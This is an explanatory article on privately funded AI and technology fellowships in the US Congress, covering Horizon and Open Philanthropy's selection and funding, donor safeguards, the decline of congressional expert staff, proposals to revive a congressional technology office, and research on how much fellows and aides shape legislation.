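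Applicants in the first round also had to write a statement of up to 200 words on how their "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals related to societal impacts of technology." In the online question-and-answer session where the organizers gave this prompt, Open Philanthropy said it might not repeat the program because it was short of people who knew both Washington and "Open Philanthropy's programmatic priorities." Luke Muehlhauser, the program officer for the fellowship, was to answer questions about Open Philanthropy's vision. All this makes it hard to believe that the grantmaker stayed at a distance. Its staff may well have left the choice of individuals to the consultants, as its spokesman Mike Levine said, but it wanted consultants who knew what it was looking for.

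Horizon probably applied the criterion itself in the second round. Its 2022 tax filing, which Siviq republishes, describes that year's fellowship work as "application screening and review," and Open Philanthropy's call had closed in September 2022. Politico therefore wrote about fellows the organizers had recruited under one of the two calls.

Zwetsloot's denial can still be literally true. The Google document did not rule out an applicant who thought that AI and biosecurity deserved far more government attention but that talk of extinction was overblown. But someone who thought catastrophic risk was a distraction would have struggled to write a convincing statement about aligning with Open Philanthropy's goals. The organizers seem to have screened for shared priorities in the first two rounds, even if they never tested anyone's beliefs.

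The language could have been removed for an innocent reason, since a new nonprofit that hoped to attract other donors had little reason to ask candidates to share its first donor's interests. Zwetsloot also spoke in the present tense in October 2023, so he may have been describing a criterion that Horizon had already dropped. According to Binghamton University, Horizon uses written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test to select its 2027 group. Whether those methods are neutral depends on what the reviewers reward.

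The best evidence for Zwetsloot comes from a critical 2025 article in the Washington Examiner, which reported that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments of some effective altruists and against overly burdensome regulation of AI. A person close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows were also skeptical of effective altruism and export controls. These examples are evidence against a strict test of belief, but they don't rule out a preference for applicants worried about AI, because the article did not report how many fellows had written such essays or when Horizon had selected them.

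### Training and matching

The training Open Philanthropy planned had little to do with AI policy itself. A partner organization was also to help train the congressional fellows, which left the donor and its consultants with less control over what those fellows heard. In its 2022 filing, Horizon reported spending $35,000 on training and education, a small amount for an effort to change fellows' views.

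The recommended career resources were less neutral than the syllabus. The organizers of the second round recommended a series of talks on policy careers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Open Philanthropy's page linked to career guides from 80,000 Hours, a group with roots in effective altruism. These resources were about getting policy jobs, but their producers believed that preventing catastrophe should be a priority.

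Fellows also met regularly with one another and with senior policy leaders during their placements, and the organizers expected "continuing social ties" to matter after the fellowship ended. A newcomer to Washington probably learns as much from the other fellows as from the course. If most of them already worry about the same risk, a fellow who doesn't could easily come to share that worry without any instruction from Horizon. This kind of influence is plausible but hard to measure, and it could occur in any fellowship whose members have similar interests.

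Matching gives the program limited power over where fellows go. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and according to Binghamton University most receive several offers. Horizon could still influence where they go through the managers it introduces and the offices it suggests for a shortlist.

Of Horizon's 15 congressional placements by November 2025, nine were with Republicans and six with Democrats, which counts in its favor. If each placement had been equally likely to go to either party, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time, so the numbers show no sign of a partisan preference. Horizon has also placed fellows at the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, and at the more liberal Brookings Institution.

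Horizon also had advisers from different political camps. Founders Pledge praised its "bipartisan advisory board." Cause IQ, another compiler of nonprofit records, lists Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, as a Horizon board member. RAND's Jason Matheny once served on the advisory board too, although Open Philanthropy was also funding RAND, on a much larger scale than Horizon.

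However, Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought Horizon was spreading concern about long-term risk, and had not accused it of favoring a party. That concern has supporters in both parties, and the 2023 licensing proposal came from one Democrat and one Republican. A donor who wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously would be happy with a nine-to-six split, since a bill usually needs votes from both sides.

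The party count does not show how many fellows went to offices that opposed new AI rules, or whether the offices that favored them did so before a fellow arrived. A fellow who joins a senator already worried about AI may simply have gone where there was AI policy work to do. But if offices tended to become worried after taking a fellow, the critics would have a much stronger case.

### Supervision and renewal

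The programs' defense is strongest on who directs the fellows' daily work. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decides his own policy and that his Horizon fellow always works under senior aides. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator makes independent decisions and puts consumers ahead of industry. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had a fellow from the AAAS cohort, and his spokesperson promised that Brown would always stand up to special interests.

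No senator's office would admit that a donor was running its policy, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. They do fit how the placements work, since the host interviews the fellow, assigns the tasks and decides what to do with the results. Politico reported no case of a donor or program instructing a fellow. The assignments Zwetsloot described were also varied. One fellow studied how to audit AI tools for equity, which is close to the work Raji wanted more of, while others worked on technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia.

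But the programs' two main arguments are in tension. They say that Congress needs fellows because its staff do not understand the technology, and that the same staff keep the fellows in check. An aide who knows little about AI can decide that a fellow should write a memo on licensing, but will find it much harder to notice that the memo overstates a risk or omits a good objection. In Moore's story about the cybersecurity bill, he could not judge the technical questions himself and had to rely on whoever answered them.

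Host offices therefore have good control over the agenda but less over the content. A second adviser would help. Heinrich and Rounds each had one because they each also hosted an AAAS fellow, but donors to both programs had an interest in AI policy.

Open Philanthropy's clearest formal power was over renewals, since a second term required its agreement in both early rounds. A fellow who hoped for another year therefore had some reason not to annoy the donor. In practice, Open Philanthropy may have left the decision to fellows and their hosts. Levine told Politico that the cost of the fellowship would depend on how many of them chose to extend, which suggests that Open Philanthropy expected to pay for whatever they decided. Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported that anyone had lost a renewal over their views.

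Donors may not have needed any of these powers. In the 2021 question-and-answer session, Open Philanthropy wrote that "a large portion of the value" of such programs comes from launching careers that include time in the US government. A donor with that aim succeeds if people who share its priorities enter government and stay there, even if it never calls a fellow or sees a draft. Horizon's assurance that hosts direct the work is probably accurate, but it does not address the less direct influence that Open Philanthropy described.

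### How fellows could agree without any screening

Even a program that chose its fellows at random from its applicants could end up with a group that mostly agrees about AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 qualified technologists are very worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that 45 of them apply, along with 45 of the other 900. Half of the applicants are worried, although only a tenth of the technologists are. If the program picks 20 applicants at random, about ten will be worried, compared with about two if it picked from all 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever one group is more likely to apply.

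There is good reason to expect people worried about extinction to apply more often, partly because of where the programs advertise. The organizers published the first two calls on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Horizon Institute for Public Service posted there again in 2025. An opportunities board also listed the same round, in Effective Altruism's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under the heading "AI safety & policy". Regular readers of these sites are far more likely than most engineers to have thought about extinction.

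The job itself also affects who applies. An AI engineer who goes to work in a Senate office usually takes a large pay cut. Someone who thinks AI may be catastrophic, or who is angry about biased hiring software, has a strong reason to accept the cut, while an engineer who thinks AI is going well has much less reason to apply. Any AI fellowship will probably attract more people who are worried about AI than optimists, whoever funds it, though the funder's name and the advertising may affect which worry is most common.

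Horizon also recruits well beyond effective altruism. Binghamton University's career office advertises the fellowship to its students, and in 2023 Zwetsloot described talks on campuses, a biosecurity workshop with Brown University and a webinar series with Texas A&M University and a nonprofit called SeedAI. He said this outreach had reached a few hundred people in about a year. The outreach should dilute the effect, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without knowing who applied.

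Horizon could test this fairly cheaply by having an outside researcher survey all applicants anonymously about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which harms Congress should address first. If applicants were more worried than technologists in general, the cause would be recruitment or self-selection. If successful applicants were more worried than the rest, reviewers would probably be favoring worried applicants, knowingly or not. A second survey at the end of the placement would show whether fellows' views had changed, though training, other fellows or the work itself could be the cause. One group of about 20 fellows would be too small to support firm conclusions, so Horizon would have to combine results from several years. By 2025 it had more than 85 current and former fellows.

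A full donor list would help readers check Horizon's statement to the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The public copy of Horizon's first tax filing does not show their names, but the figures Horizon reported indicate that the main donor was Good Ventures. A charity of this kind must report how much of its support comes from the general public, and it can generally count each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total. In 2022 Horizon received $11,937,990, so the limit was $238,760, and it reported $11,599,230 in gifts above the limit. The limit and the excess add up to $11,837,990, exactly the amount of the Good Ventures grant, which supports dating that grant to 2022.

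The same method does not work for later years because of the donor-advised funds. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Very roughly 59% of that came through such funds and 39% from Good Ventures. The remaining grantmakers, all named, together gave less than 2%.

### What each program does to limit its donors

The three programs have guarded against different kinds of donor, and each leaves a gap that one of the others partly covers.

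| | TechCongress | AAAS AI cohort | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on donors | No corporate money | Companies may give, but may not choose fellows or offices | No corporate or government money, and no donors who seek specific policy outcomes |
| Applicants who want to work only on AI | Treats this as a "red flag" | Recruited specialists for AI work | Recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology |
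| Influence that remains possible | Foundations can have causes of their own | Donors' associates can propose the program, its subject and its timing | A donor with a broad cause can supply most of the money |

Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress had refused corporate money since becoming an independent nonprofit two years earlier, and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. That protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest, a company paying for advice about its own industry. But Knight and Ford have causes of their own, and TechCongress also took a grant from Horizon.

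TechCongress's second rule, which may matter more, is to look for applicants with a general interest in technology policy. Moore is wary of people who say they want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This should make it harder for a group with a single cause to fill a class with its members. Fellows can still work on AI, as some did in three congressional offices in 2023. But a committee that needs a pandemic specialist may prefer someone who has thought about little else. The rule also depends on what applicants say in interviews, and a determined applicant can learn to claim broader interests.

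AAAS accepted the money that TechCongress refused and tried to keep the donors out of its decisions. Its safeguards seem to have worked as described, in that none of the five companies picked a fellow or an office. But they came too late to affect the most important choice, to have AI fellows in the Senate that autumn, which AAAS had already made at the suggestion of Craig Mundie, who advised two of the donors. AAAS kept the arrangement separate from its main fellowship, to which none of the five companies gave anything that year.

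Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory for grant seekers, so it would have turned down the companies that supported the AAAS cohort. Under its fundraising policy, it must also refuse donors who appear to want to influence "specific policy outcomes." A chipmaker that asked for a fellow to oppose export controls would presumably be refused. Open Philanthropy would be accepted, because it gave general support and wanted to build up a community of people over many years, with no particular bill in mind. The policy works best against donors with narrow aims, since a patient donor with a broad cause can comply with it in good faith.

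Horizon's board was not much of a check in its first year either, because two of its three voting members, Zwetsloot and his co-founder Joan Gass, ran the organization. The filing also mentions conflict-of-interest policies for selecting applicants, but these are more likely to stop a reviewer from favoring a friend than to stop a donor from influencing the whole program.

Limiting the share that any one donor may give would deal with the problem more directly. AAAS, with its pooled money, came closer to this than Horizon did. A strict limit might have kept Horizon from opening in 2022, but it would be more reasonable now that Horizon has grown, having ended 2024 with about $20 million in assets.

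## The case for permanent expert staff in Congress

A cap on each donor's share would have made Horizon less dependent on one couple, but outsiders would still have been paying people to advise Congress. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the center-right think tank American Enterprise Institute, thinks Congress should pay its advisers itself. He told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly good, especially when they persuaded technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relied on the private sector for knowledge "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself."

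Some of the fellowships' defenders agree with him. Zach Graves told Bordelon in 2023 that programs like TechCongress and AAAS were a valuable "stopgap" for committees that had lost their experts, but called Congress's reliance on fellows "suboptimal." The aide to Senator Wyden who praised fellowships in the same article said the senator wanted more money for permanent staff, "which would reduce the need for fellowships." Travis Moore, who started TechCongress because he had lacked such help as an aide, told Roll Call that the expertise "needs to live in-house."

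Even someone who believes that donors have no influence on fellows could think that Congress should not rely on gifts for work this basic.

### How Congress lost its experts

House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the drop came after Republicans won the House in 1994, having promised to cut committee staff by a third. The number fell from 1,947 to 1,258 in a year. But it had already fallen by 283 in 1993, under a Democratic majority, and neither party has reversed the cuts since. The highest count after 1995 was 1,508, in 2010. These totals appear to include clerical staff, so they measure the loss of experts only roughly.

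A 1946 law let each congressional committee hire specialists in its own subject, but members' personal offices have much less room for them. House offices typically have one aide for each committee the member sits on. In Roll Call's *You have 48 hours to become a tech expert* (2019), a former aide to a member of the House Judiciary Committee recalled having to master a narrow point of patent policy by Tuesday and the main antitrust law by Thursday. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that aides still come to him knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI."

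The agencies that serve the whole of Congress also shrank. Graves told Harvard's Ash Center that they had lost about 40% of their staff since 1989. The most obvious loss is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. Committee leaders requested studies from the office, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some answers were quick, while a full assessment could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office's budget when it closed was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Graves thinks a true equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million and would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less.

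Part of the work moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Lenhart, a technologist and aide in Congress from 2020 to 2023, cites the House antitrust subcommittee as an example of what a well-staffed committee can do. Over 16 months, it collected nearly 1.3 million documents from Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and others, and interviewed more than 240 people. When the companies' chief executives testified in July 2020, the detailed questions surprised them. She contrasts this with investigations that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media.

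Lenhart's example is a good argument for committee staff, though fellows apparently helped too. The TechCongress fellow in the Speaker's office that year worked on an antitrust report about digital markets, almost certainly the one this investigation produced. Expert staff also cannot guarantee that a bill becomes law. Lenhart's other example, a 2022 privacy bill that committee staff drafted, never passed.

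### What Congress loses when fellows leave

Kosar's main objection to fellowships is turnover. He told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so lawmakers can hardly build lasting expertise in AI or any other complex subject. This problem would remain even if donors and programs followed every ethics rule.

Legislation often takes longer than a fellowship lasts. Members introduced bills to revive the technology office in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026. A fellow with a one-year placement could have worked on only one of them, and the next fellow would have had to learn from others why it failed. Moore's figures suggest that fellows often leave involuntarily, since Congress keeps only about half of the TechCongress fellows who would like to stay.

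Low pay makes it harder for Congress to keep expert staff. According to Issue One's *Why Congress needs to invest in junior staff*, the median staff assistant in Congress earned $38,730 in 2020, and the median legislative correspondent, who typically answers constituents' mail, earned $44,050. Horizon's junior fellows earned $70,000 in 2023. Congressional pay has risen since 2020 and many fellows would qualify for better-paid jobs, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. But a young fellow who moved into an ordinary entry-level post would probably have taken a pay cut.

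Turnover also brings in people with recent technical experience, an advantage that Kosar does not mention. AI changes so quickly that an engineer who joined a committee in 2020 and stayed would have had little firsthand experience of the systems Congress was debating in 2026, whereas a new fellow might have worked on them a few months earlier. A committee could have both experience of Congress and recent technical experience by employing a permanent expert and taking fellows as well. Congress currently depends too heavily on the fellows.

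### The 2026 proposals

On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced a bill to reopen the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask it for help and get an answer within 14 days, without the board's approval. The board would still approve major studies and would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable. The director would report the party split every year, and the board would publish the report. Critics had complained, among other things, that the old office was slow and biased, and these provisions respond to both complaints.

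Like a fellowship, the new office could also bring in scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups and companies for up to a year, which would bring the same turnover problem along with industry's interests. But Congress would choose these people itself, and the bill calls for measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest. The bill does not specify any funding, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The head of the Federation of American Scientists supported the bill in the sponsors' press release, although his organization has paid for staff in federal agencies.

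Six weeks earlier, Max Moran (2026) had called for the office's return in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect. He wrote that six of the largest technology companies together employed one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which works out at more than 350 people. Moran works for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that often criticizes corporate influence, while Kosar and Graves work at right-of-center think tanks. The three agree on the remedy, though they would probably disagree about most AI bills.

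Lenhart wants to rebuild the committees' professional staff. The experts Transformer interviewed would accept several options, including a larger GAO team, more money for committees and a new office of specialists in regulation. The choice would affect who selects the staff and how long they stay.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Time in the job | Cost to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement fellow | The program picks the candidates and the office picks among them | Usually one or two years | Usually none |
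| Committee staff | Mostly the majority party | No fixed term, but the majority can change | Salaries from committee budgets |
| GAO technology team | GAO | No fixed term | Salaries from GAO's budget |
| Congressional Office of Technology (proposed) | The office, under a bipartisan board | Up to one year for outside experts | $6 million in the latest request; perhaps $100 million for a full equivalent of the old office |

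In *Technical Expertise Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Berin Szoka argues that where the experts work is secondary and that Congress should first shift money from federal agencies to itself. His two examples, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had about 2,600 employees between them, while only a few congressional aides oversaw them.

AI might cost less than expert staff, but offices would have reason to doubt its advice about the companies that make it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes reports and bill summaries for members, tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers.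 Some of the models must have been out of date by the time she testified, and current ones would very likely do much better at summaries. But an office that asked a model how to regulate its maker would still be in much the same position as Moore when he had to take his questions about a cybersecurity bill to a technology company.

### Representative Moran's AI fellow

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he would hire someone to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. No other House member appears to have directly recruited a personal aide for AI alone, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). The new hire would join an aide who already handles AI among other subjects. Moran had introduced a bill that would require the most advanced AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and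 security breaches, but he does not sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he has less access to their experts.

It is unclear who will pay the fellow. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office called the job a "paid position," and Irwin describes the recruit as part of Moran's personal staff, which suggests that the money will come from his office budget. But neither Moran nor Irwin appears to have said so directly, and in Congress the title "fellow" often means that an outside sponsor pays. If one does, the public might not find out, because the House has no form for reporting a fellow's outside pay. Moran is well placed to clear this up because he sits on the House Ethics Committee, which publishes the guidance on fellows.

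Even if the House pays, an aide in one office will not do much for the other 434 members. Irwin reports that others may follow Moran's example. Those most likely to do so are presumably members who already care about AI, so this way of hiring would do little for the least informed offices.

### Why Congress has not acted

Congress sets its own budget, so it could hire more staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, blames the decline in staff mainly on Congress's cuts to its own funding. Kosar told Transformer that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue otherwise. Graves adds that members moved staff from policy to constituent service and communications as their districts grew and digital media spread. Members have an incentive to do this because voters remember getting help with a lost benefit check, while almost nobody outside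 Congress sees a good memo on AI.

Starting to rebuild Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would cost little by federal standards. In their July 2025 *FY26 OTA Final Letter*, Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million to begin. They noted that an earlier attempt had cleared a committee by voice vote but was left out of the final spending law. The office's first-year funding would be close to the $5.2 million that Horizon, a private nonprofit that runs fellowships, spent on all its work in 2024.

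Fellowships may have weakened the pressure to hire permanent experts, since an office that can get a specialist free has less reason to pay for one. Free fellows also reduce the need for the bigger budgets that, according to the Wyden aide, would make fellows less necessary. TechCongress's funders hoped that offices would learn the value of technical staff and then hire them, and some did. Over the program's first eight years, House committee staff fell from 1,298 to 1,170. The number had been falling since 2010, so fellowships are unlikely to have caused the decline, but they have not visibly reversed it.

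The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They do not appear to have promised to rebuild congressional staff. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, told colleagues in a November letter that Congress would again act as a check on the president. Lenhart points out that the letter's list of goals includes no plan for the staff who would do this work.

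The discussion has centered on committees instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, has not taken a position on a joint committee with the House. A new panel would need staff, but it could take them from other committees.

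More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI caucus, co-chaired by Moran. When an AI system fails or is compromised, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. Members might well learn the facts faster this way, but after an accident at a company they would be relying partly on that company's own industry.

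House committee staffing has both risen and fallen under past Democratic majorities. It grew from 1,370 in 2006 to 1,508 in 2010, after Democrats took the chamber in 2007, but fell from 1,269 in 2018 to 1,178 in 2022, when they next held it. The House usually settles committee budgets in the first months of a new Congress, so the new majority's plans should be clear early in 2027. The bill to reopen the technology office will expire when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would have to introduce it a fifth time.

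### Whether staff on the public payroll would be more independent

Like fellows, permanent staff would have former employers, career plans and opinions. Hammond told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but that the company's revenue influences their view of the rules on chip sales. A committee that hired one of them would get the same knowledge and much the same outlook as if the person had come through a fellowship. Congress cannot match the companies' salaries, so it would also tend to attract people with a strong personal reason to take a pay cut, as the fellowships do. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, which may attract a wider range of people.

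The prospect of a future job could influence a permanent aide too. An aide who expects to leave for an AI company in four years has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the rules on job negotiations apply only once the talks are fairly advanced. The incentive is probably weaker than for a fellow, because a fellow knows from the first day that the placement will end.

Even "permanent" staff can lose their jobs when party control changes. The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose most of the committees' AI experts in 2027, and many Republican experts will presumably have to leave. The 1946 law required committees to hire "without regard to political affiliations," but in 1970 Congress reserved some of the posts for the minority party. Only nonpartisan bodies such as GAO, CRS and a revived technology office could keep the same experts through several changes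 of power, but their staff are not usually in the room when members negotiate a bill.

Public pay would still remove the interest that caused the 2023 dispute, because a donor with a cause or a stake in AI companies would no longer pay someone inside the office or choose the candidates it picks from. Outside groups with interests of their own would continue to advise staff. Graves, who has worked at think tanks, said in Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech* that such groups "have donors and ideologies" and that the quality of their work varies a lot. But the aide judging their advice would work only for Congress, and both chambers publish what they pay their employees.

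Aides who share their senator's politics are also easier to justify than fellows who share a donor's, because voters can remove the senator but have no power over donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna, however good the couple's intentions.

Permanent experts would also make fellowships safer by providing a technical check that most aides cannot. A GAO or CRS analyst, or a colleague on the committee staff, could compare a fellow's memo with a company's briefing. Kosar described such an expert as a "broker" who helps legislators understand "what they're not being told."

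## Whether fellows changed policy

Nobody has shown how often a fellow's advice changes what Congress does, though a permanent expert on a committee's staff could check that advice. Critics inferred influence from who paid the fellows and which offices took them, while the programs pointed out that senators make the decisions. Neither point is strong evidence of whether a bill would have been different without the fellow.

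A fellow might influence policy by persuading a senator to back a bill the senator would otherwise have opposed. A fellow might also lead the office to replace drone rules or water rights with AI among its priorities, without changing the senator's opinions. Or a fellow might help the office introduce a bill months earlier than it otherwise would have. Critics in 2023 mainly feared a change in priorities, which is harder to detect than a changed vote and matters more than a faster draft.

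### Outside help as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, asked why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or win arguments. They argued that lobbyists mostly give these allies free labor, such as policy analysis, news of what other members plan to do, and material for speeches and amendments.

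They assume that a legislator must work on a policy to influence it, has limited time and staff, and cares about several policies, some more than others. A lobbyist specializes in one or a few. The legislator therefore divides a fixed amount of effort between, say, AI and everything else, and the lobbyist's help lets the legislator get more done with that effort without changing what the legislator wants.

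Suppose a senator's aides have 200 hours a week for policy and spend a tenth of them, 20 hours, on AI. (These numbers are invented.) A lobbyist saves them ten hours by writing an AI speech that the senator had already decided to give. In the simplest version of the model, the senator still wants a tenth of the work to go to AI, so the office gets one more hour of AI work done, counting the speech, and nine more hours of everything else.

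Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in effort to use the help. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment on AI, and an aide drops other work to develop it. If each hour from the office brings another from the lobbyist, the office gets twice as much AI work for its time. A senator who responds strongly might change the office's priorities without changing any opinions, raising the office's own AI time from 20 hours to 30. The office would then get 60 hours of AI work and have ten fewer hours for other subjects.

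A full-time fellow works about 40 hours a week, and the office has to provide only supervision. If the senator in the example had the fellow work only on AI and moved the other aides off it, AI would get 40 hours instead of 20. If the aides kept working on it as before, it would get 60. An office that treated the fellow as an ordinary aide might spend only 24 hours on AI, a tenth of the new total. A fellow who specializes in AI and works on it therefore probably shifts an office toward AI even if the senator's opinions never change.

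The theory fits fellows less well in other respects. A lobbyist works only toward the group's objective, which legislators can usually learn from its public record. A fellow takes assignments from the office, which may know less about the donors behind the program. Lobbyists also tend to avoid legislators without a settled view, since they can't be sure how those legislators will use the help. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Many members probably had weak preferences about AI in 2023. A fellow is also in the office long before any vote, while the senator is deciding which problems deserve a bill. Persuasion therefore seems more likely from a fellow than from a lobbyist.

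Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to favor the most productive allies, such as committee leaders. The cluster of fellows around Schumer's group fits that prediction, though those offices also had the most use for AI specialists.

The theory explains how the host offices' denials could be sincere and still leave part of the complaint unanswered. Senators who accept help with causes they already support face no temptation, but they then spend more time on causes with rich backers than on causes without them, so "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Raji made a similar complaint, that her side could not match the network's money.

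### What staff can change

Political scientists long treated congressional aides as extensions of the members they work for. Recent studies attribute more influence to aides, but none of them examines fellows.

In *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, covering about 15,000 aides, to follow roughly 2,800 who moved between offices. If an office starts producing more bills when an aide arrives, and the aide's old office starts producing fewer, the aide is probably responsible for some of the change. They estimate that aides account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills written by high-output and low-output offices. The effect begins as soon as an aide arrives and lasts until the aide leaves, so even a one-year placement could affect how many bills an office writes.

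Kao and Ji also estimated how much bills reflect the ideology of members and of their aides. Members account for most of the difference between the parties on the usual left-right scale, and aides tend to moderate the more extreme offices. On less partisan issues, about 80% of the ideological differences come from aides. AI may have been such an issue in 2023, when a Democrat and a Republican jointly proposed licensing. But Kao and Ji did not measure AI separately, and the aides who move between offices have longer careers and higher pay than most. The payroll records they used would also normally omit anyone on outside pay, so the best data on staff influence probably leave out the fellows.

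Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) found in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* that members who had employed the same senior aides were more alike in legislative effectiveness. Members who had shared senior or policy aides also voted more alike than their other characteristics would predict. Sharing junior aides made no such difference, according to LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter*. A fellow who handles AI for a senator most resembles a policy aide, which suggests that fellows have some influence on senators' positions.

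New fellows have little experience of Congress, however, and experience seems to help most in getting a bill passed. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2020) found that experienced legislative staff help new members and committee chairs the most. Ommundsen (2023) found that in Senate committees, only senior aides' experience raises output. A fellow would therefore be more likely to influence a bill's content than whether it passes.

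Members and aides also choose each other, so an aide's advice may match a senator's vote because the senator hired someone who agreed. The same may be true of fellows and their hosts.

### What fellows are known to have done

The public evidence shows that fellows had access and did ordinary legislative work. Two Horizon fellows attended the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a closed meeting in September 2023. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) counts more than 150 experts across the nine forums held by December. Only one forum was about doomsday scenarios and similar risks. The others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, civil rights, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and explainability, and national security. If fellows or their funders were trying to fill the forums' agenda with extinction risk, they had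 little success.

Drafting legislation is a normal duty for congressional fellows, though Open Philanthropy's statement that fellows would help do it alarmed some critics. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advertised a paid summer fellowship for researchers with the same mix of tasks: studying existing law, advising members and staff, and drafting bills.

The most detailed account of an AI fellow's work comes from the member of the AAAS AI cohort who served in Senator Mark Kelly's office. According to the fellow's slides for a 2025 talk, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, AAAS interviewed the fellow by video on August 15, 2023, and made an offer three days later. The fellow analyzed AI bills, met companies, agencies and constituents, and trained the office's staff to use AI. The fellow, who worked at no cost to the office, also covered NASA, commercial space and aviation.

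The fellow, who had never written a bill before, also wrote one "from a blank page." The fellow drew up a list of ideas, and Kelly gave feedback and set the priorities. One idea was a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do, how to protect their data and how to avoid deception. The fellow then looked for a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, preferably one on the Commerce Committee. Some offices declined, one asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and another might support it but not lead it. Rounds agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill in July 2024.

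The bill did not pass. In May 2025 Kelly, Rounds, Young and Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a new version that combined it with a similar bill by Young and Schatz. It dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Two months later, the Commerce Committee had not yet acted on it.

This is good evidence that a fellow can give a senator a bill the senator might not otherwise have had. It doesn't fit either of the main suspicions about donors very well. Consumer education has little to do with extinction, and nothing in the fellow's slides suggests that AI companies asked for it, though a company would probably prefer a literacy campaign to a rule on its products. The episode also shows that other people can change a fellow's idea a lot before it gets anywhere.

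The clearest success in the public accounts, the IEEE-USA fellow's work on the national laboratories bill, did not involve AI policy.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan

Politico's report left the impression that a fellow who had recently worked at OpenAI might be helping to write a law that OpenAI's chief executive wanted. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was doing so, and the fellow's role is unknown.

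The two senators could have heard about licensing in several other ways. Altman had urged it on Congress, RAND's Jeff Alstott had circulated his proposal, and Jason Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Blumenthal sat on the Judiciary Committee and had worked on technology for years, so he did not need a fellow to hear about it. A fellow could still have influenced policy by affecting how the plan defined advanced AI or what it required of companies, without having originated the plan.

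Congress never enacted the plan. In a later talk, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), the former Kelly fellow listed the AI measures that became law in 2023 and 2024, including a pilot program for aerial refueling, a prize competition for watermarking, and research on airport safety. The fellow wrote under the list, "No AI regulation action."

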